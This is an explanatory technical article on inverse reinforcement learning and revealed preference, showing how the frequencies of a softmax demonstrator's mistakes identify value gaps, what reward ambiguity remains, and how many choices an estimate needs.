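# Recovering the size of preferences from imperfect choices: what suboptimal action frequencies reveal about value gaps

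## Choices, values and why the size of a preference matters

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what someone wants from what they do. An observer watches a person, animal or machine make choices and looks for a set of numbers that would explain those choices. Ng and Russell formalised the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), assuming that the observed behaviour was optimal. Economists study a closely related problem, revealed preference, in which they infer people's preferences from their choices.

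Biologists have applied the method to animal behaviour, and engineers use it when they cannot specify a machine's goal but can show it examples. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that how accurate the inferred preferences must be depends on their purpose. An engineer who wants a machine to copy a skill can accept inferred preferences that differ from the demonstrator's real ones, as long as the copy works, but someone who wants to know what the demonstrator cares about needs the inferred preferences to match the real ones.

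### Demonstrators, rewards and values

The demonstrator is the person or agent whose choices the observer watches. At each moment the demonstrator is in some state (the parts of the situation that matter for the decision) and picks one of the available actions. The action leads to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

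Taking an action in a state earns a reward, a number that may be negative. The reward is what the observer wants to learn. Later rewards usually count for less, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward one step away counts γ times its face amount, a reward two steps away γ² times. The value of an action, or Q-value, is its immediate reward plus the discounted reward to expect afterwards:

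$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

Here s is the state, a is the action, s′ is the next state, and V(s′) is the discounted reward expected from s′ onward. A visit to the dentist has a low immediate reward but, for most people, a high value. The value gap, Δ, is the difference between the values of two actions available in the same state.

Demonstrators choose by value, so their behaviour is direct evidence of value gaps but only indirect evidence of rewards. To recover the rewards, the observer has to separate an action's immediate reward from the value of what follows. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, call this the fundamental challenge of the field. The difficulty disappears when there is a single choice and nothing follows it, because reward and value are then equal.

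### The optimal and the softmax demonstrator

An optimal demonstrator always takes an action of highest value. Several actions may tie, but Cao and colleagues note that such a demonstrator typically uses one action in each state. A small change in the rewards usually does not affect its choice, but a larger one can make it switch abruptly to another action.

A softmax demonstrator makes mistakes, and makes expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones. The probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of β times its value:

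$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\,Q(s,a'))}$$

The sum runs over all actions available in the state and makes the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter β measures how sharply choice responds to value. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks at random, and as β grows the choices approach those of an optimal demonstrator. Since β appears only as a multiplier of values, doubling it has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every value.

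Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning mostly call choices that follow this rule "Boltzmann-rational", while economists call the rule the Luce choice rule or the multinomial logit model. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) notes that the two are equivalent. Some papers use a temperature equal to 1/β, so a high temperature means noisy choice. Skalse and Abate call β itself the "temperature", so it helps to check which definition a paper uses.

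Authors also make different assumptions about how the demonstrator expects to choose later. Skalse and Abate define a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator as one that errs in the present choice but values each action as if every later choice would be optimal. Cao and colleagues study a demonstrator that earns a bonus for keeping its choices random and counts future bonuses in the value of an action. The versions agree when no choices follow the present one. These are all models, and people may well not choose this way.

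### Three actions

Suppose a state has three actions, A, B and C, worth 3, 2 and 0, and β = 1. An optimal demonstrator always takes A. For the softmax demonstrator, exp(3) is about 20.09, exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1. Dividing each by their sum, about 28.47, gives probabilities of about 70.5% for A, 26.0% for B and 3.5% for C. In a thousand choices, the observer should expect about 705 As, 260 Bs and 35 Cs.

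Both B and C are mistakes here. B is worth 1 less than A to the demonstrator and C is worth 3 less, and the demonstrator takes B more than seven times as often as C. With β = 2, the shares of A, B and C would be 87.9%, 11.9% and 0.2%. With β = 5, the demonstrator would take A 99.3% of the time and C about three times in ten million, so an observer with an ordinary amount of data would probably never see C.

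The frequencies depend only on the gaps between values. Values of 103, 102 and 100 would produce exactly the same frequencies, because the factor exp(100) appears in every term and cancels. So the observer can't learn how good the options are in absolute terms, even from a softmax demonstrator.

### Why order is not enough

Suppose the observer must now choose, on the demonstrator's behalf, either B for certain or a fair coin flip between A and C. The flip is worth 1.5 on average and B is worth 2, so the observer should take B. If B were worth 1, the order of the three actions would be the same, but the observer should take the flip.

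| Case | Demonstrator | Takes A | Takes B | Takes C | Right choice for the observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B worth 2 | optimal | 100% | 0% | 0% | B |
| B worth 2 | softmax, β = 1 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 3.5% | B |
| B worth 1 | optimal | 100% | 0% | 0% | the flip |
| B worth 1 | softmax, β = 1 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% | the flip |

The optimal demonstrator behaves identically in both cases, and its choices don't even reveal that B is better than C. Having it choose between two actions at a time would reveal the full order, but the order is A, B, C in both cases, so knowing it doesn't help with the flip. The softmax demonstrator takes B 26.0% of the time in one case and 11.4% in the other, so an observer who sees enough choices can tell the two cases apart.

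Ordinal utilities record only the order of preferences, while cardinal utilities also record the relative distances between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows with a short calculation why ordinal utilities cannot rank gambles. One gamble offers even odds of two prizes with utilities 2 and 4, and another offers even odds of prizes with utilities 0 and 5. Their averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble ranks higher. If the utilities are only ordinal, 10 can replace 5, because the four prizes keep their order. The averages are then 3 and 5, so the second gamble ranks higher.

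The observer needs to know how far B lies along the way from C to A. A gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise is worth 3p. It beats B when p is above two thirds if B is worth 2, and when p is above one third if B is worth 1. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, turned this into a way of measuring preferences. The probability at which a person is indifferent between the gamble and the sure thing gives the sure thing's place on the scale. In the Encyclopedia's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a three-quarters chance of Cardiff (with Amsterdam otherwise), then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The method assumes that people judge gambles by their average worth, and von Neumann and Morgenstern stated the conditions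 people's preferences must meet for this description to fit.

So even a demonstrator who never errs can reveal the size of a preference if offered the right gamble. A single choice involving the coin flip would settle the question. But each such choice only shows whether a value is above or below one threshold, and an observer working from recorded behaviour cannot choose the gambles.

### Copying is not always enough

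In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) accept that an observer can copy a perfect demonstrator without knowing the sizes of its preferences, as long as the observer has to act in the same environment. They construct a case, much like the coin flip, to show how copying fails when the environment changes.

The example has two places and two actions. Arriving at the good place gives a reward of θ, a whole number of at least 1 that the observer does not know. One action leads there for certain, and the other leads to the bad place, with a penalty of 1. An optimal demonstrator goes to the good place whatever θ is, so the observer learns nothing about θ. A softmax demonstrator goes there more often when θ is larger, so an observer who knew β and the exact frequencies could calculate θ.

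Then the rules change. In one version, the old action leads to the bad place and yields 0, while the alternative has a 40% chance of reaching the good place and otherwise yields −1. The alternative yields 0.4θ − 0.6 on average, which is a loss of 0.2 if θ is 1 and a gain of 0.2 if θ is 2. Chan and colleagues define a series of such changes, each with a different threshold, so that acting well under all of them requires knowing θ exactly. The series is artificial, but the need to know the size of preferences also arises in real settings. Cao and colleagues trace the same concern to the economist Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that people's decision rules shift when policy shifts. A forecaster who knows only how people behaved under the old policy will therefore struggle to predict what they will do under a new one.

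Developers of language models face a version of the coin-flip problem. They commonly fine-tune a model on the verdicts of raters who pick the better of two responses to a prompt. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two candidate models on three prompts. One corrects a critical medical error on a single prompt, an improvement worth 100. The other has better style on the remaining two, worth 0.2 each, so it wins two of the three comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method that uses only such verdicts can select the most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of candidates.

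Training involves trade-offs of this kind. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through one training run, the overall loss (the measure of error that training reduces) fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Their proof concerns single verdicts, and repeated choices hold more information. They doubt that this extra information is enough in practice, partly because most datasets contain only one comparison for each pair of responses. They prefer to ask raters how much they would pay for an improvement.

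### The question

Ng and Russell knew that many rewards fit the same optimal behaviour. For example, a reward that is equal everywhere fits any behaviour, since every action ties for best. To choose among the candidates, they suggested favouring a reward that separates the observed policy from other policies as sharply as possible. This rule produces definite value gaps, but nothing the demonstrator did supports them.

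Softmax behaviour narrows down the reward much more than optimal behaviour does. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that an observer who knows an optimal policy completely can determine the reward only up to changes that keep the same actions optimal. If the observer instead knows a softmax policy completely, and knows β, only two kinds of change remain possible, and neither alters a value gap. One moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering its average. The other, potential shaping, raises or lowers the values of all the actions in a state by the same amount.

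These results assume complete knowledge of a policy, but real observers have a limited number of choices from demonstrators whose noise they do not know. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, observe that the field still typically assumes a single optimal demonstrator, although the data often come from several imperfect ones, such as robot operators of uneven skill or the human raters of language models. Chan and colleagues found in simulations that several kinds of irrational demonstrator allowed better inferences about the reward than a perfectly rational one, provided the observer had the right model of the irrationality. They had expected perfectly rational behaviour to be the most informative.

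## Reading value gaps off choice frequencies

An observer who assumes that a demonstrator is optimal can infer from its choices only that the chosen action is worth at least as much as each alternative. If the observer instead assumes that the demonstrator follows a softmax rule, the choice frequencies give equations that can be solved for the value gaps.

### What an optimal policy leaves open

In the three-action example, an observer who sees an optimal demonstrator choose A learns only that A is worth at least as much as either B or C, no matter how many times the demonstrator chooses it.

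These inequalities determine the feasible reward set, which contains all rewards compatible with the observed behaviour. Write a* for the action the demonstrator takes in state s. To build a reward that makes a* optimal everywhere, choose any number v(s) for each state, and any penalty p(s,a) of zero or more for each unchosen action. The penalty of a* itself is zero. Then set

$$R(s,a) = v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')] - p(s,a)$$

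Adding the discounted future value, γE[v(s′)], to both sides makes the left side the value of the action and the right side v(s) − p(s,a). Since a* has no penalty, its value is v(s), as the construction assumed, and no action has a higher value. Conversely, for any reward that makes a* optimal, if v(s) is the value of a* and p(s,a) is the gap between the values of a* and a, the formula gives back that reward. It therefore covers the whole feasible set.

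The first two terms form a shaping term, which shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount. The penalties are the value gaps the observer wants to recover, and optimal behaviour constrains only their sign. For instance, a reward function could give a fixed positive reward for the observed action in every state and nothing for any other action. A reward of 1 would explain the behaviour as well as a reward of 1,000. Cao and colleagues use an example of this kind to show how little optimal behaviour reveals.

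### The log-ratio

For a softmax demonstrator, write Z(s) for the sum that makes the probabilities in state s add up to one. Divide the probability of one action, a, by that of another, b:

$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)} &= \frac{\exp(\beta Q(s,a))/Z(s)}{\exp(\beta Q(s,b))/Z(s)} \\[4pt]
&= \frac{\exp(\beta Q(s,a))}{\exp(\beta Q(s,b))} \\[4pt]
&= \exp\big(\beta\,[Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)]\big)
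\end{aligned}$$

The second line follows because Z(s) is the same for both actions and cancels. The third uses the rule that dividing exponentials subtracts their exponents. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)} = \beta\,\big[Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)\big]$$

The log-ratio on the left, which the observer can estimate by counting how often A and B are chosen, equals β times the value gap. No other action appears in the equation, so the observer can compare A with B without knowing what other actions were available.

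Suppose 1,000 choices split into 705 As, 260 Bs and 35 Cs, and β = 1. The gap between A and B is log(705/260), or about 0.998, and the gap between A and C is log(705/35), or about 3.003. The true gaps are 1 and 3, and the discrepancies come from rounding the expected counts to whole numbers. A real sample would also differ from the expected counts by chance. The gap between B and C is log(260/35), or about 2.005, although an optimal demonstrator would have chosen neither.

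Economists have used this relation for decades. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) traces it to Hotz and Miller, who showed in 1993 that choice probabilities determine differences in value. This let them estimate a model of people's preferences without solving the whole decision problem again for each candidate set of preferences.

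The gaps are gaps in whatever value the demonstrator's softmax acts on, with or without bonuses for future randomness.

### What the frequencies do not show

If the observer does not know β, the log-ratio gives only β times the value gap. The ratio between two gaps does not depend on β, so the observer can still tell that A exceeds C by three times as much as it exceeds B. This places B two thirds of the way from C to A, which is enough to solve the coin-flip problem.

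The scale matters when the observer compares people. Someone who picks A over B 73% of the time may care a lot about the difference but choose carelessly, or care little but choose carefully. Van der Laan and colleagues fix the temperature at 1 and express all rewards in the resulting units. This convention is standard and does not imply anything about how strongly anyone feels.

The other unknown is a constant for each state. The observer may learn that A beats B by 1 in one state and by 2 in another, but cannot tell from the choices within these states which state the demonstrator would rather be in. Earlier choices help only in part, because a demonstrator that often takes an action leading to the first state may like that state or may like the immediate reward of going there.

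### Which rewards fit the same behaviour

Cao and colleagues derive the feasible reward set of a softmax policy for their demonstrator with a randomness bonus. The bonus is proportional to the entropy of its choice probabilities, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. For any numbers v(s), exactly one reward produces the observed policy and makes v(s) the value of each state, with bonuses included:

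$$R(s,a) = v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')] + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

No other rewards fit. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) prove the same characterisation for continuous states in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*.

This formula has the same shaping term as the one for an optimal policy, but a multiple of the log-frequency replaces the free penalty. The new term is also a penalty, because the logarithm of a probability below one is negative. It is larger for rarer actions, and the observer no longer has to guess its size.

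Counting the free numbers shows how much this narrows the set. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers. An optimal policy leaves the observer to choose n numbers v(s) and n × (k − 1) penalties, again n × k in total. The penalties cannot be negative, but none of the numbers is fixed. A softmax policy provides k − 1 independent frequencies in each state, which leaves n numbers free, as Cao and colleagues point out. In a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves, the observer has 400 free numbers if the demonstrator is optimal and 100 if it follows a softmax policy.

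The theorems on optimal and softmax policies amount to a list of changes that behaviour cannot reveal:

| Change to the reward | Optimal policy | Softmax policy, β fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | same | same |
| Moving reward between an action's possible outcomes, same average | same | same |
| Doubling every reward | same | different, unless all actions tie |
| Lowering the reward of an action the optimal demonstrator never takes | same | different |

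*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* uses such lists to compare sources of data. One source is "no more ambiguous" than another if any two rewards that produce the same data from the first also produce the same data from the second. By this standard, a softmax policy is less ambiguous than an optimal one, because every change to the reward that preserves softmax behaviour also preserves optimal behaviour, while the last two rows show changes that preserve only optimal behaviour. An observer can use the same test to check whether a source is good enough for a purpose, which it is if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same decision.

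Mistakes alone do not reveal the size of value gaps. An epsilon-greedy demonstrator takes the best action except on a fixed share of occasions, when it picks at random from all the actions. If that share is 10%, it takes A 93.3% of the time and B and C 3.3% each, whether B is worth 2 or 1. The log-ratio would put both gaps at about 3.3. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) states that greedy and epsilon-greedy policies show which action is best but contain no information about relative differences.

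Rolland and colleagues extend their results beyond the logarithm to demonstrators whose bonus is some other strongly convex function of the choice probabilities. The observer then uses a different function to turn frequencies into gaps, but the conditions for recovering the reward stay the same. They acknowledge that real people do not follow the idealised model, and they leave open whether this flexibility helps to describe real people.

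### From values to rewards

When actions have later consequences, the observer still has to get from value gaps to rewards.

Suppose a demonstrator can either stop and receive 2 now, or go on and receive nothing now and 4 at the next step, with no rewards after that. With a discount factor of 0.5, going on is worth 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, the same as stopping, so a softmax demonstrator chooses each option with probability 0.5. If going on instead gives 1 now and 2 at the next step, it is worth 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and the probabilities are the same. No number of observed choices at this discount factor can show which of the two sets of rewards the demonstrator faced.

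The change from "0, then 4" to "1, then 2" is an instance of potential shaping. It lowers the value of the middle state by 2 and pays the demonstrator half of that, 1, for going there. The compensation is exact only because the discount factor is 0.5. A more patient demonstrator, with a discount factor of 0.9, would need 1.8. Here are the choices of both kinds of demonstrator, with β = 1 for the softmax one:

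| Rewards for going on | Discount factor | Value of going on | Gap over stopping | Softmax goes on | Optimal goes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 50% | indifferent |
| 1, then 2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 50% | indifferent |
| 0, then 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 83% | always |
| 1, then 2 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 69% | always |

At a discount factor of 0.9, the softmax demonstrator behaves differently in the two cases, while the optimal demonstrator goes on in both. An observer who has seen softmax choices at both discount factors can solve for the immediate reward for going on, x, and the later one, y. The even split gives x + 0.5y = 2. A share of 83% gives a log-ratio of about 1.6, so x + 0.9y = 2 + 1.6 = 3.6. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves 0.4y = 1.6, so y is 4 and x is 0.

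### When two environments are enough

Cao and colleagues extend this idea to two demonstrators who share the same rewards but have different discount factors, or act in environments where the same actions have different effects. The observer knows both policies, both discount factors and both sets of transition probabilities. Each policy alone determines the reward only up to a shaping term. A reward that fits both policies must be expressible with a shaping term from each environment, so the remaining ambiguity depends on how many shaping terms the environments have in common.

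They call the pair of environments value-distinguishing if the only common terms are trivial. In symbols, let w and w̃ be any two functions of the state, and let a tilde mark the second environment. Suppose that for every state and every action

$$w(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[w(s')] = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}[\tilde w(s')]$$

The pair is value-distinguishing if this always forces w or w̃ to be constant. When the condition holds, either the two policies determine the reward up to a single additive constant, or no reward fits both. If no reward fits both, the observer can conclude that the demonstrators did not share a reward or did not choose as the model assumes.

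The definition is awkward to test, since it refers to all possible functions. Rolland and colleagues replace it with an equivalent condition that a computer can check directly. For each action, write the transition probabilities as a matrix T with one row and one column per state. Then stack the matrices for all k actions and both environments:

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2n-1$$

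Here I is the identity matrix and n is the number of states. The observer has 2n unknowns, one value for each state in each environment. The rank is the number of independent equations relating these unknowns, and the one missing equation corresponds to the constant that the observer can never recover from behaviour. The condition is necessary and sufficient, so a lower rank means other rewards remain feasible.

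If the environment is the same and only the discount factors differ, a simpler version of the test applies. The observer subtracts the transition matrix of each other action from that of the first action and stacks the results. The stacked matrix must have rank n − 1, which means the actions must lead to different enough places from enough of the states. The stop-or-go example fails this test because it has three states (start, middle and end) but offers a real choice in only one, so the rank is 1 when it needs to be 2. The observer could solve it only by knowing in advance that stopping gives a reward of 2 and that nothing follows the end.

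Rolland and colleagues tested the condition on simulated problems. In 100 randomly generated environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was 35 every time, as the theorem requires. On a grid of 100 squares, they recovered the reward up to a constant from two demonstrators with the same discount factor, one of whom slipped to a random neighbouring square 40% of the time and the other 20%. Varying the discount factor also worked. These tests used the demonstrators' exact policies, so they confirm the algebra but give little evidence of how well the method would work with a limited record of choices. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations can be nearly redundant even when the rank is right, so that small errors in the estimated frequencies cause large errors in the reward.

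Finding two suitable demonstrators may be harder than solving the equations, because few pairs of people want exactly the same things and differ only in patience. The observer would also have to know how patient each one is. It is more realistic to watch one person adapt as circumstances change, and Rolland and colleagues note that their results cover this case if the person's rewards stay fixed.

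A deadline can also help an observer separate present rewards from later ones, because the demonstrator's choices shift as less of the future remains. Cao and colleagues consider a demonstrator who has a fixed number of steps left and whose rewards do not change over time. The observer knows the payoff at the end. If every action's outcome is certain, the demonstrator can stay in the starting state, and every state can be reached from there within d steps, then d + 1 steps are enough to determine the reward up to a constant. It is less clear that people's rewards stay constant as a deadline approaches.

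An observer can also learn about the rewards of optimal demonstrators by changing the environment. Cao and colleagues cite work from 2016 and 2017 by Amin, Singh and others showing that optimal behaviour in several well-chosen environments can reveal a reward up to its scale and a constant, provided the reward depends only on the state. The observer must be able to choose the environments, much as it would have to choose the gambles it offers a person who never errs.

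### Rewards that no behaviour reveals

Rolland and colleagues prove that, in environments with an exogenous variable, an observer cannot recover some parts of the reward, however many softmax demonstrators they watch. An exogenous variable, such as weather, customer demand or stock prices, changes depending only on its own past, not on the demonstrator's actions.

If rain makes a fisher stay in the harbour more often, the log-ratios show how rain changes the value gap between going out and staying in. They can't show how much the fisher dislikes rain itself. Adding 10 to every reward on rainy days would leave the fisher's behaviour unchanged, because every action gains the same amount and no action makes rain more or less likely.

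This rules out full recovery of the reward in many real settings, but the observer may not need it. Rolland and colleagues also give a rank condition under which any reward compatible with two demonstrators leads to the right policy in a third environment. They tested it on a grid where wind pushed the demonstrator around. After four demonstrators, each with a different mix of wind directions, further ones added no information about the reward. The recovered reward was still not unique, but it produced the right policy under a mix of winds none of the four had faced.

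In a model of a firm deciding how much to invest, with productivity as the exogenous variable, the rank was 552, short of the 799 needed for full recovery. The observer could again predict the firm's behaviour when productivity became much more volatile. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), they could recover the weights exactly. Because the behaviour alone did not determine the reward, this result is only as good as the choice of quantities.

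### Estimating rewards from a record of choices

All of these theorems assume exact choice probabilities. Van der Laan and colleagues and Belomestny and colleagues instead use a finite record of choices, and both begin by treating the logarithm of the estimated policy as if it were the reward. This is legitimate because that logarithm is the feasible reward with v(s) = 0 in every state.

Van der Laan and colleagues show that the observer can compare policies with this stand-in without learning the true reward, because a shaping term adds the same amount to every policy's total value. At each step it subtracts the discounted value of the next state, and at the next step it adds that value back. Only the term for the starting state remains, and it cancels when the observer subtracts one policy's value from another's. The result holds only if the discount factor and the effects of actions are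 the same as when the demonstrator chose.

An observer who wants the reward itself has to adopt a convention that selects one member of the feasible set. Van der Laan and colleagues let the observer fix the average reward in each state under some reference policy, for example by giving an "outside option" a reward of zero. Belomestny and colleagues select the reward whose average square is smallest, weighting each state and action by how often it occurs. For the single choice between A, B and C with β = 1, the conventions give:

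| Convention | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-frequency as reward | −0.35 | −1.35 | −3.35 |
| C fixed at zero | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Smallest average square | 0.36 | −0.64 | −2.64 |

The numbers differ, but the gaps are 1 and 3 in every row. In Ng and Russell's method, the gaps came from the rule for choosing among rewards that fit an optimal policy. Here the convention doesn't affect the gaps, at least while the environment stays the same. If the environment changes, two rewards that led to the same predictions before can lead to different ones, as "0, then 4" and "1, then 2" did.

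Van der Laan and colleagues also provide confidence intervals, which flexible methods for inferring rewards generally lack. They estimate the quantity of interest, then correct for the errors introduced by estimating the policy. In simulations with 10,000 recorded sequences, the correction cut the average error from 0.082 to 0.014 when they estimated the value of a fixed policy. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in 97% of runs. With 2,500 sequences, coverage fell to between 90% and 94%, depending on the quantity.

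They then applied the method to 731 episodes of acute illness from a 1987 American survey. On each day of illness, an employed person chose whether to go to work and whether to see a doctor. The researchers estimated that barring doctor visits during the first three days would reduce visits by about 0.22 per episode and raise the total value of people's choices by about 0.4.

Removing C also raises the average value of the softmax demonstrator's choices, from 2.64 to 2.73, because the demonstrator can no longer make its worst mistake. This gain from losing an option seems odd, and it depends on treating some choices as mistakes. The softmax rule also describes people who never err but have private reasons that the observer can't see, such as a worrying symptom. Van der Laan and colleagues set out both interpretations, which give identical choice frequencies. If people have private reasons,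 the figure of 0.4 leaves out the value of acting on them, and the restriction cannot make people better off once that value is counted.

In the same data, the estimated rewards depend much more on the assumed discount factor than comparisons between policies do. The researchers did not know how much people discounted the future, so they repeated the analysis with daily discount factors of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. The gain from the restriction barely changed (0.38, 0.38 and 0.41). But the reward at the start of an illness for staying home without seeing a doctor rose from 0.18 to 0.46 to 0.86, measured against a day at work without seeing a doctor, which was fixed at zero. Its confidence interval included zero at 0.90 and ran from 0.35 to 1.37 at 0.99, so any conclusion about whether these people liked staying home depends partly on how patient they are assumed to be.

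Belomestny and colleagues show that if a model with a fixed number of parameters can describe the policy, the average squared error in the reward falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of recorded choices. If the observer assumes only that values vary smoothly with the state, the error falls more slowly, at a rate that depends on how many numbers describe the state. For values that are smooth to second order, ten times as much data cuts the squared error by a factor of about 4.6 when two numbers describe the state, but only about 1.9 when ten do. They also prove that no method can improve on this dependence on the amount of data by more than logarithmic factors.

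The error measure weights each action by how often the demonstrator takes it. In the three-action example, a mistake about the reward of C would count only one twentieth as much as an equally large mistake about A. An estimate can therefore have a low average error and still be far off on the largest gap.

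## How noisy a demonstrator and how many choices

The log-ratio formula turns choice probabilities into value gaps, but an observer has only counts. Suppose a demonstrator with β = 1 chooses 100 times between A, worth 3, and B, worth 2, so the true gap is 1. The expected split is about 73 As to 27 Bs, which gives an estimate of log(73/27), or 0.99. Splits of 68 to 32 and 78 to 22 would also be unsurprising, and they give estimates of 0.75 and 1.27. The typical size of this error depends on the number of choices and on how noisy the demonstrator is.

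### How much one choice reveals

Fisher information measures how much an observation reveals about an unknown number. Statisticians calculate it by taking the logarithm of each outcome's probability, differentiating it with respect to that number, squaring the result, and averaging over the outcomes.

With two actions, the softmax demonstrator takes the better one with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)). The derivative of log p with respect to Δ is β(1 − p), and the derivative of log(1 − p) is −βp. Squaring both and weighting them by their probabilities gives

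$$I(\Delta) = p\,\beta^2(1-p)^2 + (1-p)\,\beta^2p^2 = \beta^2\,p(1-p)$$

Independent choices add their information, so n choices carry n times as much. If n is large, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the true gap) is one over the square root of the total:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\Delta) = \frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

For the 100 choices between A and B this is 0.23, in line with the spread of estimates above.

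The observer doesn't know p, but can estimate the standard error of a log-ratio from the two action counts, n₁ and n₂, as √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). In the earlier example with 705 As, 260 Bs and 35 Cs, the gap between A and B was 0.998, with a standard error of 0.07, and the gap between A and C was 3.003, with a standard error of 0.17. The 1/35 term makes up 95% of the variance in the second estimate, so a hundred more As would hardly improve it.

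### The best noise level for one gap

A larger β has two opposing effects in the information formula. It raises β², which reflects behaviour's greater sensitivity to value, but it lowers p(1 − p) because errors become rarer.

To find the best compromise for a given gap, hold Δ fixed and write x for βΔ. Multiplying the information by the constant Δ² gives x²p(1 − p), which is the quantity to maximise. The logarithm of x² has derivative 2/x, and the logarithm of p(1 − p) has derivative 1 − 2p. At the maximum the two sum to zero, so

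$$x\,(2p-1) = x\tanh(x/2) = 2$$

The solution is x ≈ 2.40, where p is about 92%. A demonstrator therefore reveals the most about the size of a gap when they choose wrongly about one time in twelve.

*On the Hauck-Donner Effect in Wald Tests* (Yee, 2020) reaches the same equation from a different problem. A Wald test divides an estimate by its standard error and treats a large ratio as evidence of a real effect. Hauck and Donner noticed in 1977 that this ratio can start to fall as the effect grows, so a very strong effect can look weaker than a moderate one. In the simplest case, where one group splits evenly and only the other group's share π varies, Yee shows that the ratio starts to fall where log(π/(1 − π)) = 2/(2π − 1), which is the equation above. Its solution is a log-ratio of 2.40, or odds of about 11 to 1. The two problems have the same answer because an estimate divided by its standard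 error is the inverse of its relative error.

The literature on experimental design gives a different figure, 82%, because it usually estimates two unknowns. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (Atkinson and Woods, 2015) discusses experiments such as one from 1935 that exposed groups of about 60 beetles to eight levels of an insecticide. Doses that kill every beetle or none give little information about how the death rate depends on dose. In logistic regression, the log-odds of death equal a constant plus a slope times the dose. If we treat β as the dose, the slope is the value gap, and the constant is zero because a demonstrator with β = 0 picks each action half the time.

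If the constant is also unknown, the usual criterion is D-optimality, which minimises the joint uncertainty about the two numbers. Atkinson and Woods report that the best design splits the observations equally between log-odds of −1.54 and 1.54, where the response probabilities are 17.6% and 82.4%. The calculation is the same as before except that x(2p − 1) must equal 1 instead of 2. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) calls these points the shoulders of the curve, on either side of its steep middle.

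If the demonstrator may lean towards one option for reasons unrelated to value, such as favouring whatever is on the left, the observer should look for choices where the demonstrator picks the better option about 82% of the time. The observer should also put the better option on the left half the time, to separate the lean from the value gap. If there is no such lean, 92% is the better target.

The exact percentage also depends on the shape of the noise. *Optimal Design for Probit Choice Models with Dependent Utilities* (2020) studies comparisons between options with normally distributed noise. In this model, the best difference between two options maximises the squared difference times a power of the information weight, the counterpart of p(1 − p). When only one gap is unknown, the power is one, and the maximum falls where the better option is chosen about 94% of the time.

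Asking which noise level is best makes sense only because the record of choices is finite. Chan and colleagues measure how informative a demonstrator is by the mutual information between its policy and the reward, which is how much knowing the policy reduces uncertainty about the reward. They prove that a softmax demonstrator can be arbitrarily more informative than a fully rational one. But their measure assumes the policy is known exactly, so with two actions every finite β above zero scores equally well. An observer who has only counts of the actions chosen needs far more data at some values of β than at others.

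### How many choices it takes

For a relative error of 10%, the standard error must be a tenth of the gap, which requires

$$n = \frac{100}{x^2\,p(1-p)}$$

choices. If the observer knows β, this gives:

| βΔ | Share of better action | Choices for a 10% error | Worse choices expected among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 10,100 | 4,547 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 509 | 137 |
| 2.4 | 91.7% | 228 | 19 |
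| 5 | 99.3% | 602 | 4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,028 | 1 |

In the top rows of the table, the demonstrator makes many errors, but the error rate hardly depends on the gap. At βΔ = 0.2, the demonstrator takes the better action 55% of the time. In 100 choices, chance typically moves that share by five percentage points, which is as much as the preference raises it above 50%. For gaps this small, the required number of choices is roughly 400/(βΔ)², so halving the gap quadruples it.

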